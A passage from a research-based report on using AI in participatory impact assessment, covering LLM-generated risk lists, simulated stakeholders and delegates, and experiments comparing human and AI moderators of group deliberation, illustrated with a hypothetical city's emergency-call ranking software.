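A second experiment is more useful to conveners. Eleven teams of young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, brainstormed about the same product. Five teams started from a list of risks identified by practitioners, and six from an equally long list generated by the software. The teams with the software's list found 21.1 risks on average, compared with 15.6 for the others. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference came from knock-on effects. Eleven teams is a small sample, and no team worked without a list, so some of the difference may be because the practitioners' list limited the risks people thought of.

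The broadest comparison is *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026). It used the Futures Wheel, a method in which participants list the consequences of a technology, then the consequences of those, and so on for three rounds. LLM agents did this for four products, including a talking toy and a "griefbot" that imitates a dead person, and produced 27 to 47 distinct risks per product. Without AI, a group of human experts produced 7 to 17 and a group of laypeople 14 to 20.

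Expert raters judged 93 per cent of the agents' risks to be systemic, meaning that they would spread through society. The share for human lists was usually much lower, in one case only 12 per cent. Style probably explains some of this gap. The agents wrote phrases such as "regulatory fragmentation", while a layperson wrote that people could lose their jobs, and a rater looking for systemic risks will tend to prefer the grander wording. Different raters also scored the two sets of lists. They found the human risks less original, but more likely and more severe.

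The agents' lists were also repetitive. Even after software removed duplicates, three of the 31 griefbot risks were versions of the same one, increased demand for mental health services. Seven specialists who reviewed the lists set aside some items as too vague or as true of any AI system.

The same specialists added 19 risks that the agents had missed. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy that somebody was hurting her, and whether the school or the police would ever find out. Similarly, a refuge worker would probably ask within minutes what the city's ranking software does when a caller hangs up because her partner has walked into the room.

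The gains may also depend on the subject. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes ten workshops with 54 people, in which only some teams had AI help. AI improved the teams' lists for a companion chatbot, but made little difference for a system that allocates donated kidneys. The call-ranking system looks more like the kidney case, because it also rations scarce medical help. Current LLMs have more medical knowledge than GPT-4.1 mini, the small model Fröhling and colleagues used for their agents, so they may now do better on specialist subjects, though they may still lack knowledge of what happens in a particular call centre at night.

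### How to build a simulated stakeholder

A simulated stakeholder is an LLM instructed to respond as a member of some group would. The persona, or description of that member, can be very thin. Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, built theirs for an AI tool that decides whether patients need surgery, and for two other systems, in these steps:

1. An LLM names nine stakeholders: three kinds of user, three groups the system affects directly and three it affects indirectly.
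2. The researchers put each stakeholder into one line, such as "surgeons using" the tool. That line is the entire persona.
3. They reword the line in six ways, for example by changing the word order or the punctuation, while trying to keep its meaning.
4. An LLM-based tool reads each version and picks risks from a standard catalogue published by IBM. A risk counts for a stakeholder only if the tool picks it for every version that produced any risks at all.
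5. Another tool writes a rule to explain each verdict. An IF clause gives the reasons for it, and a DESPITE clause gives the considerations against it.

An interactive diagram then shows the disagreements. Each stakeholder is a bubble, sized by its number of conflicts, and lines join stakeholders in conflict. Clicking on a bubble brings up the rules, with the clashing clauses highlighted. Under a surgeon's rule, for example, there might be no risk if a doctor reviews every decision, while under a patient's rule there is a risk despite that review. The diagram would help a moderator see at once that the two sides disagree about the value of human review.

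The stakeholders disagreed on 20 of 30 risks for a fraud-detection system, 14 of 25 for a self-driving vehicle and 10 of 47 for the surgery tool. These numbers are hard to interpret because a single dissenting stakeholder counts as a conflict. Suppose all nine personas should carry a certain risk, but each has a 5 per cent chance that one of the rewordings makes the tool drop it. The chance that all nine keep it is 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent. In the other 37 per cent of cases, the diagram would show a conflict caused only by the wording.

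The United Nations University worked with partners in Singapore and South Africa to develop a system with fuller personas, which Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe in *KITA AI*. Each persona combines demographic traits with a set of values. For the city, one might be a retired heart patient who wants to save as many lives as possible, and another a recent immigrant who cares most about equal treatment. The user or an LLM chooses the personas, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that "a missing voice cannot be recovered" later in the process.

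The personas then debate under fixed rules. Each objection must quote the argument it disputes, and the software treats unanswered objections as conceded. It keeps only the proposals that withstand the objections. Unlike the Habermas Machine, the system can end without an agreed text, in which case it reports the disagreement and each side's reasons. It also assesses the proposals against several standards, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

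*Who Sees the Risk?* and *KITA AI* are demonstrations, because neither compares its personas with real surgeons, patients or immigrants. *KITA AI* includes a mode that replays past policy debates using only information from before the decision, and another that changes the facts so that the LLM cannot simply reproduce what happened, but it gives no scores for either. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that nobody should treat the output as a consultation with the population.

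The studies by Zhou, Fröhling and Govers involved real people, but they tested lists of risks rather than personas. Comparing a whole list with the one AI practitioners wrote does not show that a simulated parent shares real parents' worries. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that simulated stakeholders may be caricatures of marginalised groups, since LLMs learn from biased text.

### Delegates for real people

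An AI delegate represents one living person, who can correct it. *Habermolt* describes a public website that uses such delegates. Each delegate interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. At intervals she chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about her. It writes an opinion on her behalf, ranks the proposed group statements and sometimes adds one of its own. The site picks the winning statement by the Schulze method and recalculates the result whenever somebody changes an opinion or a ranking.

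The user does not have to be present or even know that the discussion exists. A weekly email shows her which of her agent's contributions is most likely to misrepresent her, and she can edit or withdraw it. She can also send her agent to a particular discussion, and it first interviews her on that topic.

By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, and they had written 2,404 opinions. The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions they wrote after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive.

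The LLM most likely filled the gaps in its notes with its own standard view. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Similarity is also an indirect measure, because people can agree with one another. A direct test would compare each agent's opinion with one its user wrote before seeing it.

Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site itself had ever corrected an opinion their agent gave. The other 83 may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions, or they may never have checked them. A council that counted all 91 as participants would be assuming that those 83 were satisfied.

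According to *Habermolt*, an earlier paper by Jarrett and colleagues (2025) set a formal standard for delegates, which is that the group should reach the same outcome with the delegate as it would have reached with the person they represent. This suits a group of five, but among 1,000 people one opinion hardly ever changes the outcome, so a delegate could completely misrepresent a man who stammers and still meet the standard.

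AI delegates could still help some people whom every other route misses. A woman who cannot safely attend a meeting could brief a delegate in private, if she trusts the city with her answers and nobody else reads her phone. But the city would first have to reach her, and the software does not help with that.

### Who stays away from an AI-run discussion

Using AI to widen participation could also drive some people away, as the German survey that Sharoff cites suggests (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*). In February 2025, each of the 1,850 respondents read about six tasks in an organised discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Three of the tasks, chosen at random, were described as done by AI, and the other three as done by a human. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part.

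People's interest averaged about 4 points and was 0.30 points lower for the AI versions. That difference is about 0.15 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much answers vary), so the effect on a typical person is small. People also expected the AI versions to have lower-quality discussions. They were especially hesitant about AI that summarises, organises or adds up opinions, which is where its supporters expect it to help most. They did not mind AI checking facts, even though LLMs sometimes make facts up.

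The effect was strongest among people who saw few benefits or serious risks in AI, and weaker among those who used AI often or thought it could have something like a personality. People who saw great benefits were, if anything, keener on the AI versions. Interest in politics and a liking for hard thinking predicted interest in taking part, whoever ran the discussion, but income and education did not. Organisers therefore could not tell from education quotas that AI sceptics were missing.

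This matters more for the emergency-call case than for a flood or a pesticide, because the residents would be judging an AI system. Suppose half the city's residents are sceptical of AI, and 4 per cent of both sceptics and non-sceptics would normally accept an invitation. If the letter mentions an AI moderator and only 3 per cent of the sceptics accept, their share of the volunteers falls from 50 to 43 per cent. A quota for attitudes to AI would restore the proportions, but the sceptics who took part would probably be the milder ones.

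People who have experienced AI moderation seem less troubled by it. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Stanford's online platform in which participants rated AI-run discussions as highly as human-run ones on several measures, including whether the group had considered opposing arguments. This finding and the German survey's can both be true, because the Stanford participants had already agreed to take part, while a convener sending out invitations is approaching people like the German respondents. The city could offer a table with a human moderator and note-taker to anyone who prefers one, which would cost little if only a few people asked.

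### Preparing, checking and replacing

The case for using AI is strongest in preparing a meeting. Generating a list of possible harms with AI takes almost no effort, and participants can discard the bad suggestions. The main danger is that they stop looking for harms that aren't on the list. The city's moderator could ask everyone to write down their own worries before showing them the software's list.

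AI is also useful for checking a guest list, if the convener uses it only to add names. Following up a suggested group takes only a few phone calls. But more than half of the practitioners' risks had no match in the software's lists, so an LLM's failure to mention a group is no reason to leave it out. The assessor could also go through the combined list of harms and ask which invited guest has seen each one happen. If no guest has seen a particular harm, that suggests someone is missing from the guest list.

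OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* warns that if governments can simulate citizens with AI, they may come to believe they no longer need to consult them. It says governments should not treat simulations as a substitute for their duty to involve people, though "synthetic citizens" could be useful in very specific contexts, such as representing future generations in long-term policy. Enríquez and colleagues, who are much more enthusiastic about AI in deliberation, also want people to supply the opinions and reach the conclusions themselves.

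The case for replacing human participants with simulated ones is strongest for people who cannot attend, such as callers who have to whisper. A simulated caller might be better than having no one speak for them, but a human proxy, such as the director of a women's refuge, would be better than either. She has met many such callers, other members can question her about them, and she can refuse a bad deal and explain why in public. A simulated caller can also produce a refusal, but somebody at the council or the company wrote its instructions and can change them. It might also agree to terms that no real caller has accepted. A moderator could reasonably read its objections aloud, clearly labelled as simulated, but it should not have a vote.

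Future generations are a harder case because no real person can report their experience. Simulating them might help a panel consider long-term effects, but nobody could check the simulation against the people it represents.

For living people, a trial could settle much of the dispute. Before the city switched on the ranking software for a year, researchers would ask roughly 50 people from each exposed group what they expected to go wrong and how serious it would be. Simulated members of the same groups would answer the same questions, and so would refuge workers, speech therapists and a random sample of residents. None of the respondents would see the others' answers. At the end of the year, the researchers would compare each set of predictions with the failures that had occurred. Existing studies mostly rely instead on experts' opinions of whether a risk sounds likely or new.

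The researchers should also question the exposed people again after two weeks, because people do not always give the same answers twice. If they repeated 80 per cent of their own judgements, a simulation that matched 75 per cent would be close to the best possible result. The researchers could test AI delegates in the same way, comparing each delegate's answers with those of its own user.

Finally, the researchers could randomly assign several citizen panels to hear from either real members of the exposed groups or simulated ones, tell each panel which it was hearing, and compare the conditions the panels wrote. If the simulations predicted the serious failures as well as the refuge workers did, and the panels that heard simulations wrote equally protective conditions, the city could rely on simulations for advice about people it had failed to reach. It would still need a real person to accept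 or reject an agreement on those people's behalf.

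## How much a human or AI moderator should intervene

Choosing members well does not guarantee that everyone is heard. In the hypothetical city, the director of the women's refuge may say nothing for an hour because the company's engineer keeps talking. A moderator who cuts the engineer off gives the director a chance to speak, but may also make the other members think the company is in the wrong. Almost any intervention can affect the result as well as the conversation, so practitioners disagree about how often a moderator should step in.

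Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, distinguish interventions in the process from interventions in the content. A moderator intervenes in the process by keeping time, inviting a quiet member to speak or summing up the discussion, and in the content by recommending an option or supplying a new argument. Few people object to timekeeping, and few want a moderator to tell the group what to decide, but other interventions are harder to classify. A summary counts as process, for example, even though whoever writes it has to choose what to include.

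### A 90-minute session

Suppose the city's round table is holding the fourth of its eight monthly meetings. Its eight members have to agree what should happen during the trial to a call in which nobody speaks. They already have the results of the study they commissioned, in which the software placed about one whispered call in five too low in the queue. The moderator might divide the time like this:

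| Minutes | Step | What the moderator does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Opening | States the question and what the group should have by the end |
| 5–21 | First round | Gives each member two minutes, without replies |
| 21–46 | Probing | Asks for reasons, examples and consequences |
| 46–56 | Restating | Reads back the main points and lets members correct them |
| 56–76 | Options | Tries out wordings for the draft agreement |
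| 76–90 | Closing | Records what the group has settled, what is open and who does what next |

The moderator opens with a question narrow enough for the group to answer in the session. If she asks "What should happen to a call in which nobody speaks?", the group might produce one paragraph for the draft, whereas discussing "Is the software safe?" could take up the whole 90 minutes.

The moderator starts the first round with the refuge director and the man who represents people with speech impairments, because early speakers often shape the rest of the discussion. She asks members what they have seen happen on such calls before asking what they want, since people find it harder to give up a position once they have announced it. Giving everyone two minutes would be unfair to the man, who stammers, so she gives him four and takes the extra time from the discussion.

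In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) used a similar sequence when an LLM moderated ethics discussions among 45 science and engineering students. Most stages of the 75-minute activity opened with 90 seconds in which anyone could offer an idea. Students then alternated between longer statements and questions to one another, and each stage ended with a wrap-up. The sequence follows a model of group decisions in which people gather many ideas, struggle with their differences and finally narrow the ideas down. Because the struggle is uncomfortable, a moderator who wants a pleasant meeting may end it too soon.

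In the city, the police representative suggests calling silent callers back. The moderator asks the refuge director what would happen at the caller's end, and the director explains that a violent partner could learn from the call whom the caller had contacted. Nobody else has thought of this. The moderator gives no opinion, but she chooses whom to ask, and if she put all her questions to the refuge director, she would in effect be taking a side.

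She then restates the director's point as "a person should listen to every silent call, and nobody should ring back". The director corrects her, saying that ringing back is fine if the caller has pressed a key to show that it is safe. The other members have now heard the point twice, and the second version is better. If the moderator had not waited for the correction, her version would have gone into the minutes.

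By minute 40 the engineer has spoken for 9 of the last 19 minutes, nearly four times an equal share. The moderator can write his main point on the board so he doesn't need to repeat it, ask to hear from people who have not spoken, or go round the table again. If none of this works, she can talk to him alone during a break. Starting with the mildest measure makes sense because she might lose the company's cooperation if she rebukes him publicly.

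The engineer also says the software has never misjudged a whispered call. It is usually better for the moderator to ask how his claim fits with the study than to stay silent and hope somebody objects, or to tell him he is wrong. The members chose the study's method together, so she is adding nothing of her own. If the group had no agreed evidence on the point, she would record the claim as open and pass it to the members who supervise the fact-finding.

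The closing gets fourteen minutes because vague endings cause trouble later. The moderator reads the new paragraph aloud and asks whether anyone finds it unacceptable. The company does not yet know what it would cost to send every silent call to a person, so she writes down who will find out and by when.

### Restrained and active styles

A moderator at one of Fishkin's Deliberative Polls would do much less of this. Gelauff and colleagues summarise his centre's one-page guidelines, which include the advice that less intervention is better. The table compares this style with what an active mediator would typically do.

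| Situation | Deliberative Polling moderator | Active mediator |
|---|---|---|
| A member says something false | Does not correct it | Asks for the source, or points to agreed evidence |
| A member's point is unclear | Does not rephrase it | Restates it and asks whether that is right |
| Nobody has raised one side of the argument | Encourages the group to consider it | Asks who would object, and why |
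| Members wonder how many of them agree | Does not take a show of hands | Tests support for a particular wording |
| Members disagree | Leaves the disagreement alone | Looks for a trade or a new option |

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* that mediators also differ in their approach. The American legal scholar Leonard Riskin distinguished mediators who assess each side's case from those who only help the parties talk. If a union has sued a city, the first kind might say who would probably win in court, while the second would ask both sides what they expect a judge to do. Robert Bush and Joseph Folger, in *The Promise of Mediation* (1994), wanted mediation to give people more control over their conflict and more recognition of each other.

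Light moderation suits a Deliberative Poll because its organisers want to measure what people think after hearing balanced arguments. If the moderators corrected participants, summarised the discussion and looked for compromises, the final survey would partly measure the moderators' influence. Uncorrected false statements can also distort the results, so the organisers rely on the briefing, the experts and the other participants to counter them.

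An active moderator is more useful at a round table, which has to produce a text that several organisations will keep to. Round-table members can also resist a pushy moderator better than most citizens can, because they know the subject, can consult colleagues between meetings and can refuse to sign. A resident on a citizens' jury has little of this protection, so her moderator should help with the procedure and leave the wording of the recommendations to the jurors. If a group disagrees about values, such as whether a machine should rank calls at all, any moderator should ask for reasons but not press members to trade concessions.

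Large assemblies often have a chair as well, whose role is harder to define. According to *Reflections from the Chair*, the Irish prime minister nominates the chair, who runs the assembly and afterwards represents its recommendations to politicians. A chair who will have to defend the recommendations has a reason to prefer ones that are easy to defend. The assembly on biodiversity loss live-streamed and recorded all its sessions, so outsiders can at least check how its chair behaved.

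### Experiments with human moderators

Both styles assume that a moderator can influence the outcome, and some experimental evidence supports this. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013), by Paolo Spada and James Raymond Vreeland, found that non-neutral moderators could sway participants. This supports the Deliberative Polling rule against moderators expressing opinions. It is less relevant to active mediators, who may ask hard questions of every side without favouring any.

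A group's decision rule also affects who speaks. In experiments described in *The Silent Sex* (2014), the political scientists Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg had groups of five discuss how to redistribute income. They randomly varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. Under majority rule, women in the minority spoke for much less than an equal share of the time. The gap disappeared when groups with a few women had to decide unanimously, and when women were a large majority in groups that decided by majority.

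A likely explanation is that a majority can ignore a lone woman unless it needs her consent. Unanimity does not help women in every group, because it gives a minority of men the same power. For the city, the finding suggests that a near-unanimity rule reduces the need for the moderator to intervene, because it gives the refuge director a reason to speak and the engineer a reason to listen.

Moderation may also keep like-minded groups from becoming more extreme. In Finnish experiments by Kim Strandberg and his colleagues, people who already agreed with one another tended to become more extreme in their opinions when they talked freely, but not when they had a moderator and rules that called for reasons. The experiments tested the moderator and the rules together, so the rules alone might have been enough.

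None of this evidence shows whether an active or a restrained moderator does better at the same task, so the case for matching style to purpose rests mostly on reasoning and practitioners' experience.

### A platform without a moderator's voice

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform intervenes about as little as a moderator can. It hosts video discussions for small groups, ideally of 8 to 15 people, and has no face or voice apart from recorded prompts that introduce each topic. Its designers want participants to run the discussion themselves instead of deferring to a moderator. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025.

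A participant who wants to speak clicks a button. If nobody else is talking, her microphone opens for 45 seconds; otherwise, she joins a queue that everyone can see. An urgent interruption can last 15 seconds. After 20 seconds of silence the software prompts the whole group, and it sends a private prompt to anyone who has said nothing for a set time, usually three minutes. Some prompts mention the briefing argument that the group has discussed least.

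Participants decide when to change topic by private vote, which any of them can start. The vote passes if at least two people agree and they make up more than half of those who respond. If a topic overruns its time by 20 per cent, the software usually moves on regardless. The software also scans the live transcript for abuse. When it detects abuse, or one participant reports another for it, the rest of the group votes, and a human supervisor sees the result and decides what to do.

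An hour fits 80 turns of 45 seconds, or eight per person in a group of ten. The 45-second cap doesn't limit the number of turns, so a confident speaker can rejoin the queue at once while a shy one may never join it. The designers tried a weighted queue and found it slightly more equitable, but they chose the simple queue because participants could not easily see how the weighted one worked.

The platform is restrained but not entirely neutral. Somebody wrote the arguments in the briefing, and prompting the group about the least discussed one is based on the assumption that it deserves more attention. The software may keep bringing up an argument that the group has ignored because it is weak.

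### The trials in Finland and Nepal

A trial in Finland in November 2023 compared the platform with human moderators. According to Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, the organisers randomly assigned participants to online discussion with automatic moderation, online discussion with a human moderator, or face-to-face discussion with a human moderator. Participants discussed drug policy and the taxation of fuel and motoring. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted to a similar extent in all three settings.

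*Good deliberation regardless of mode*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, compares face-to-face groups, online groups with a human moderator, and online groups on a platform where software moderates. The design is strong. Comparing the two kinds of online group mainly shows the effect of replacing the human moderator with software, and comparing the human-moderated online groups with the face-to-face ones shows the effect of meeting online. Two of the researchers work at Stanford, which runs the platform, but most are at Finnish universities.

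A 2025 trial in Nepal tested the platform under harder technical conditions. The 268 people who used it discussed agricultural policy by audio only. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings mostly held there.

In 2025 Nesta, a British innovation charity, ran 36 workshops on AI in public services and randomly assigned 280 people to meet online or in person. Both formats used the same core team of human facilitators and the same plan. Nesta found no evidence that meeting in person was better, but with only 18 workshops of each kind, it could have missed a modest difference.

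These results make automated moderation a reasonable choice for a Deliberative Poll. They do not show that moderators have no effect on the quality of a discussion, because similar changes of opinion could come mainly from the briefing. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites research on citizens' juries in which attitudes shifted more while people gathered information and reflected than during the formal discussion. Gelauff and colleagues also say they have not managed to reproduce online the camaraderie that grows over coffee and shared meals. A round table needs that camaraderie more than a panel that meets once does.

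### AI moderators that join the conversation

Two recent trials tested whether an LLM can go beyond opening microphones and get people to share what they know. They used a task called a hidden profile. For example, four people might have to choose between two suppliers. All of them know the same two advantages of supplier B. Supplier A has four advantages, but each person knows a different one. Everyone therefore sees B ahead by two to one, although A would win by four to two if they pooled their information.

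Alsobay and colleagues gave a task of this type to 281 groups of five, who had ten minutes in a text chat to choose the host city for a sporting event. Some groups had no moderator, and some saw a single reminder to share information. Others had a moderator, either an additional participant without special training or GPT-4o, an LLM from 2024. The LLM wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it.

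Groups with an LLM moderator mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without a moderator. In 61 per cent of the LLM-moderated groups, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39 per cent of the unmoderated groups. But the LLM-moderated groups did not make better decisions. Of these groups, 23 per cent chose the best city, compared with 31 per cent of unmoderated groups and 30 per cent of human-moderated groups, and these differences could easily be due to chance. All the members started with information that favoured the same wrong city, and facts about that city seemed to weigh more heavily in their choice.

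A newer trial had a better result. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates. After each message, an LLM scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, the LLM wrote a message of that kind. If somebody posted in the meantime, it discarded its own message and started again.

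All three members chose the right candidate in 33 per cent of the groups without a moderator and in 57 per cent of those with an LLM moderator. The LLM did not know who the right candidate was, so it could only have helped by changing the discussion. However, a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and the moderated groups were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from members agreeing more often rather than judging better.

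It is hard to say why the results differ. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, which intervened only when that seemed useful and could challenge the group. Their task may also have been easier, because each member's information pointed to a different candidate and the group had no shared mistake to overcome. The city's round table resembles the second trial more than the first in this respect, because the company and the union also start from different positions.

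Moderation can also shift a group's decision without increasing agreement. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed for five minutes at a time how to divide money among charities. The researchers donated real money, 7,200 dollars in all. One experiment with 204 people compared three LLMs as moderators, and another with 675 people compared two styles of LLM moderation with none. Moderation did not significantly increase agreement, but most groups agreed closely anyway, which left little room for improvement.

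With one style of AI moderator, the share of the money that participants gave to a charity called the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower than without a moderator. The researchers think that the AI sometimes repeated one member's unusual proposal, which made the proposal look more established than it was. This analysis was exploratory, but the mechanism is plausible, and a human moderator could make the same mistake. However, if twenty people moderate twenty tables, their biases may partly cancel out, whereas one AI system could have the same bias at every table.

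The AI moderators were also wordy. In the first charity experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 539 words per five-minute discussion, while the three humans together averaged 116.

Liu and colleagues tried to make an AI moderator more restrained. They first ran 432 conversations in groups of three, moderated by an LLM that followed instructions written by the researchers. The tasks were a political discussion, a negotiation over money with unequal bargaining power, and a choice of charity. Another LLM then used the transcripts and participants' feedback to write a playbook of 53 rules. Under some rules, the moderator stays silent while members are exchanging messages quickly, or when one of them has just asked another a question. Other rules favour asking one person a single question and discourage suggesting numbers.

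The researchers, who call their whole method GUIDE, then used the playbook in 462 conversations with new participants. The moderator wrote 29 per cent fewer words and spoke 25 per cent less often than the one in the earlier study. Reported friction fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale, and people felt slightly more comfortable speaking. But the researchers compared two separate studies and did not assign people to the two moderators at random, so differences between the participants may explain some of these changes. Both moderators were AI, so the comparison cannot show whether either was better than a human moderator or no moderator.

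The share of negotiating groups that agreed on a valid division of the money fell from 85 to 77 per cent when the moderator intervened less. The drop was not statistically significant, but it raises the possibility that a quieter moderator makes a meeting more pleasant and an agreement less likely.

### How participants rate an AI moderator

Participants tend to like AI moderators more than the outcomes justify. In the study by Alsobay and colleagues, participants rated the LLM about 0.6 points higher than human moderators on a five-point scale for summarising, and 0.4 points higher for encouraging people to share information, but they also found it 0.4 points more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for a human moderator, and it addressed members individually much more often. Some people appreciated being addressed individually, but one wrote that it "made me feel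 a bit pressured".

Most participants in the second charity experiment preferred having an AI moderator to having none, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. The records do not support this, as messages were no more evenly spread among members with an AI moderator than without one. Participants' own ratings after each round also showed no gain. The average score for feeling heard was 4.4 with either AI moderator and 4.5 without one. People who cared more about the outcome were less likely to want an unmoderated discussion, which may be encouraging for round tables, whose members usually care a great deal.

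It also matters whether the moderator addresses the whole group or each member privately. Córdova and colleagues tested both with an LLM. The two versions led to equally accurate decisions, but people rated the shared moderator higher on seven of eight questions, and some disliked that the private one told each member something different. At a round table this could be a serious problem, because the company would want to know what the AI had said to the union. A human mediator also sees the parties separately, but everyone knows that she does, and they can ask her what she is trying to achieve.

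Expectations may also explain some of the ratings. Liu and colleagues asked people beforehand whether they were willing to have an AI moderator, and satisfaction afterwards was only about a tenth of a point higher than willingness on a five-point scale. A city should ask participants what they think of the moderator, but it should also record who spoke and check whether the final text includes what they said.

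### AI-guided reflection before the discussion

An AI system can also help people prepare for a discussion and then take no part in it. Li and colleagues tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The groups discussed work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), federal funding for public broadcasting, or police use of live facial recognition.

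Before meeting, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot. It asked for their opinion, helped them separate what they knew from what they assumed, and invited them to imagine how an opponent might reason. Others spent the same time writing answers to similar questions on their own. A third group watched an unrelated video.

The researchers then scored each discussion for qualities such as giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and trying to build agreement. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected alone. A difference of 0.31 means that about 62 per cent of the chatbot groups would score above the median video group. Talking to the chatbot helped groups whose members disagreed at the start, but made no detectable difference where nobody disagreed.

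Reflecting alone did not improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did. This may be because people writing alone mostly list arguments for their own side, while a chatbot can ask them about the other side.

Opinions changed by about the same amount from beginning to end in all three conditions, so the chatbot does not seem to have made people change their minds more than they otherwise would have. The scoring is the weakest part of the study. The same LLM ran the reflection chats and did the scoring, so it might have given higher scores to the kind of argument that its own questions encourage. The researchers compared its scores with another model's and checked 108 messages by hand, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

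Seven minutes of preparation takes little of a citizen panel's time and is worth trying. Round-table members might use the same tool differently. The company's engineer could imagine the union's arguments to understand them, or to prepare rebuttals.

### From short chats to real disputes

Most of the evidence on AI moderators that speak during discussions comes from strangers who typed to each other for a few minutes and never met again. The members of the city's round table will meet for eight months, and each is accountable to an organisation. How far the findings apply to them depends on the task.

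They apply best to tracking participation. An LLM that detects silent members in a chat can probably do so in a meeting if it receives an accurate transcript. However, it would have to say less. Reading a 79-word message aloud takes about half a minute, so a moderator that did this every 90 seconds would take up a third of the meeting.

The findings on sharing information apply less well to stakeholder round tables. In a hidden-profile task, people forget to mention facts or do not realise that they matter, and a reminder can help. The company may withhold its error rates because it could lose the contract by disclosing them. A reminder will not change that, but a confidentiality rule might.

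These experiments provide the least evidence about reaching agreement. Their participants could change their minds without consulting anybody, whereas the union's representative may be convinced at the table and still have to vote no. The GUIDE negotiation comes closest to a real dispute, because its participants had unequal power and money to lose. But none of them had members to answer to, a lawsuit in progress or a reason to consider how the others had behaved in the past. The question of how long some callers may wait so that others wait less also has no correct answer, and Córdova and colleagues say it remains open whether their moderator would help with such questions.

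On this evidence, the city could reasonably run a large citizen discussion on the Stanford platform, but it should have a trained person moderate the round table. Software could send the moderator private notes, for example that the association's representative has not spoken for 25 minutes, and she could decide whether he is being ignored or is just listening. This would avoid the long messages and keep a person answerable for each intervention. The trials above did not test this arrangement, so its benefits are a guess.

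Research still lacks a trial in which trained mediators and talking AI moderators work with real stakeholders. Alsobay and colleagues used untrained human moderators, and the Finnish trial tested a platform designed to say very little. A simple comparison of whole round tables would require too many of them. If half normally reach agreement, researchers would need about 93 round tables with each kind of moderator to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 70 per cent.

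A smaller trial could compare meetings instead. Suppose twenty cities are considering the same call-ranking software, and each holds a round table of eight meetings. Researchers would randomly assign one of three kinds of moderation to each of the six meetings between the first and the last: a trained mediator alone, the same mediator with private AI notes, or an AI that speaks to the group while the mediator stands by. That would give 120 meetings, about 40 of each kind. Moderators would follow the restrained rules in ten randomly chosen cities and moderate actively in the other ten, which would separate the effect of moderation style from the effect of using AI.

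Grönlund and Herne explain in *Experimental methods* that the control group in a deliberation experiment can either just fill in the surveys or discuss freely without the deliberative elements. Free discussion is the better control for studying moderation, because comparing a moderated group with one that only answers surveys would not separate the effect of moderation from the effect of talking. Few cities would leave a real dispute without a moderator, so researchers might have to test unmoderated discussion on citizen panels.

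Before each meeting, the researchers would interview the members in confidence about what they knew and what they planned to keep to themselves. Afterwards they would measure how much of this came out and how long each member spoke, and ask whether members recognised their own points in the minutes. Each city's round table would keep the same moderation style throughout, so the researchers could judge the style by whether the organisations accepted the agreement and still kept to it a year later. The effect of AI on agreements would be harder to isolate, because every city would have had some meetings with it. The trial could start only if all the members let an AI system listen to confidential talks, which the company might refuse if a competitor had built the system.

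## What a round table should produce and whether decision-makers use it

The moderator closed the city's fourth meeting by asking whether anyone found the new paragraph on silent calls unacceptable. The same eight people might have answered differently if she had asked who supported it or called for a vote. Renn and Schweizer want conveners to specify whether the goal is a consensus or only a snapshot of diverse opinions. Members need to know this from the first meeting so they know whose refusal will matter.

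### Decision rules and bargaining power

| Result | What it takes at a table of eight | Fewest members who can stop it | What the council receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous agreement | Eight members say yes | 1 | A text that every organisation supports |
| Agreement nobody blocks | No member objects strongly enough to stop it | 1, who has to object openly | A text that every organisation can live with |
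| Majority vote | Five members say yes | 4 | A text and a count of votes |
| Ranked options | Each member ranks every option | None | An order of preference |
| Report with dissents | Most members approve a main text, and the others add objections | None | A main view and the reasons against it |

Unanimity gives the most power to whoever loses least if the talks fail. Suppose seven members have agreed on a trial with strict conditions, and the company says it will sign only if it may keep the recordings. The company can sell its software to another city, while the others would lose eight months of work, so they will probably make some concession. Unanimity also favours the status quo. If the city has not yet bought the software, one opponent can keep it out, but if call-takers already use it, one supporter can block every new restriction.

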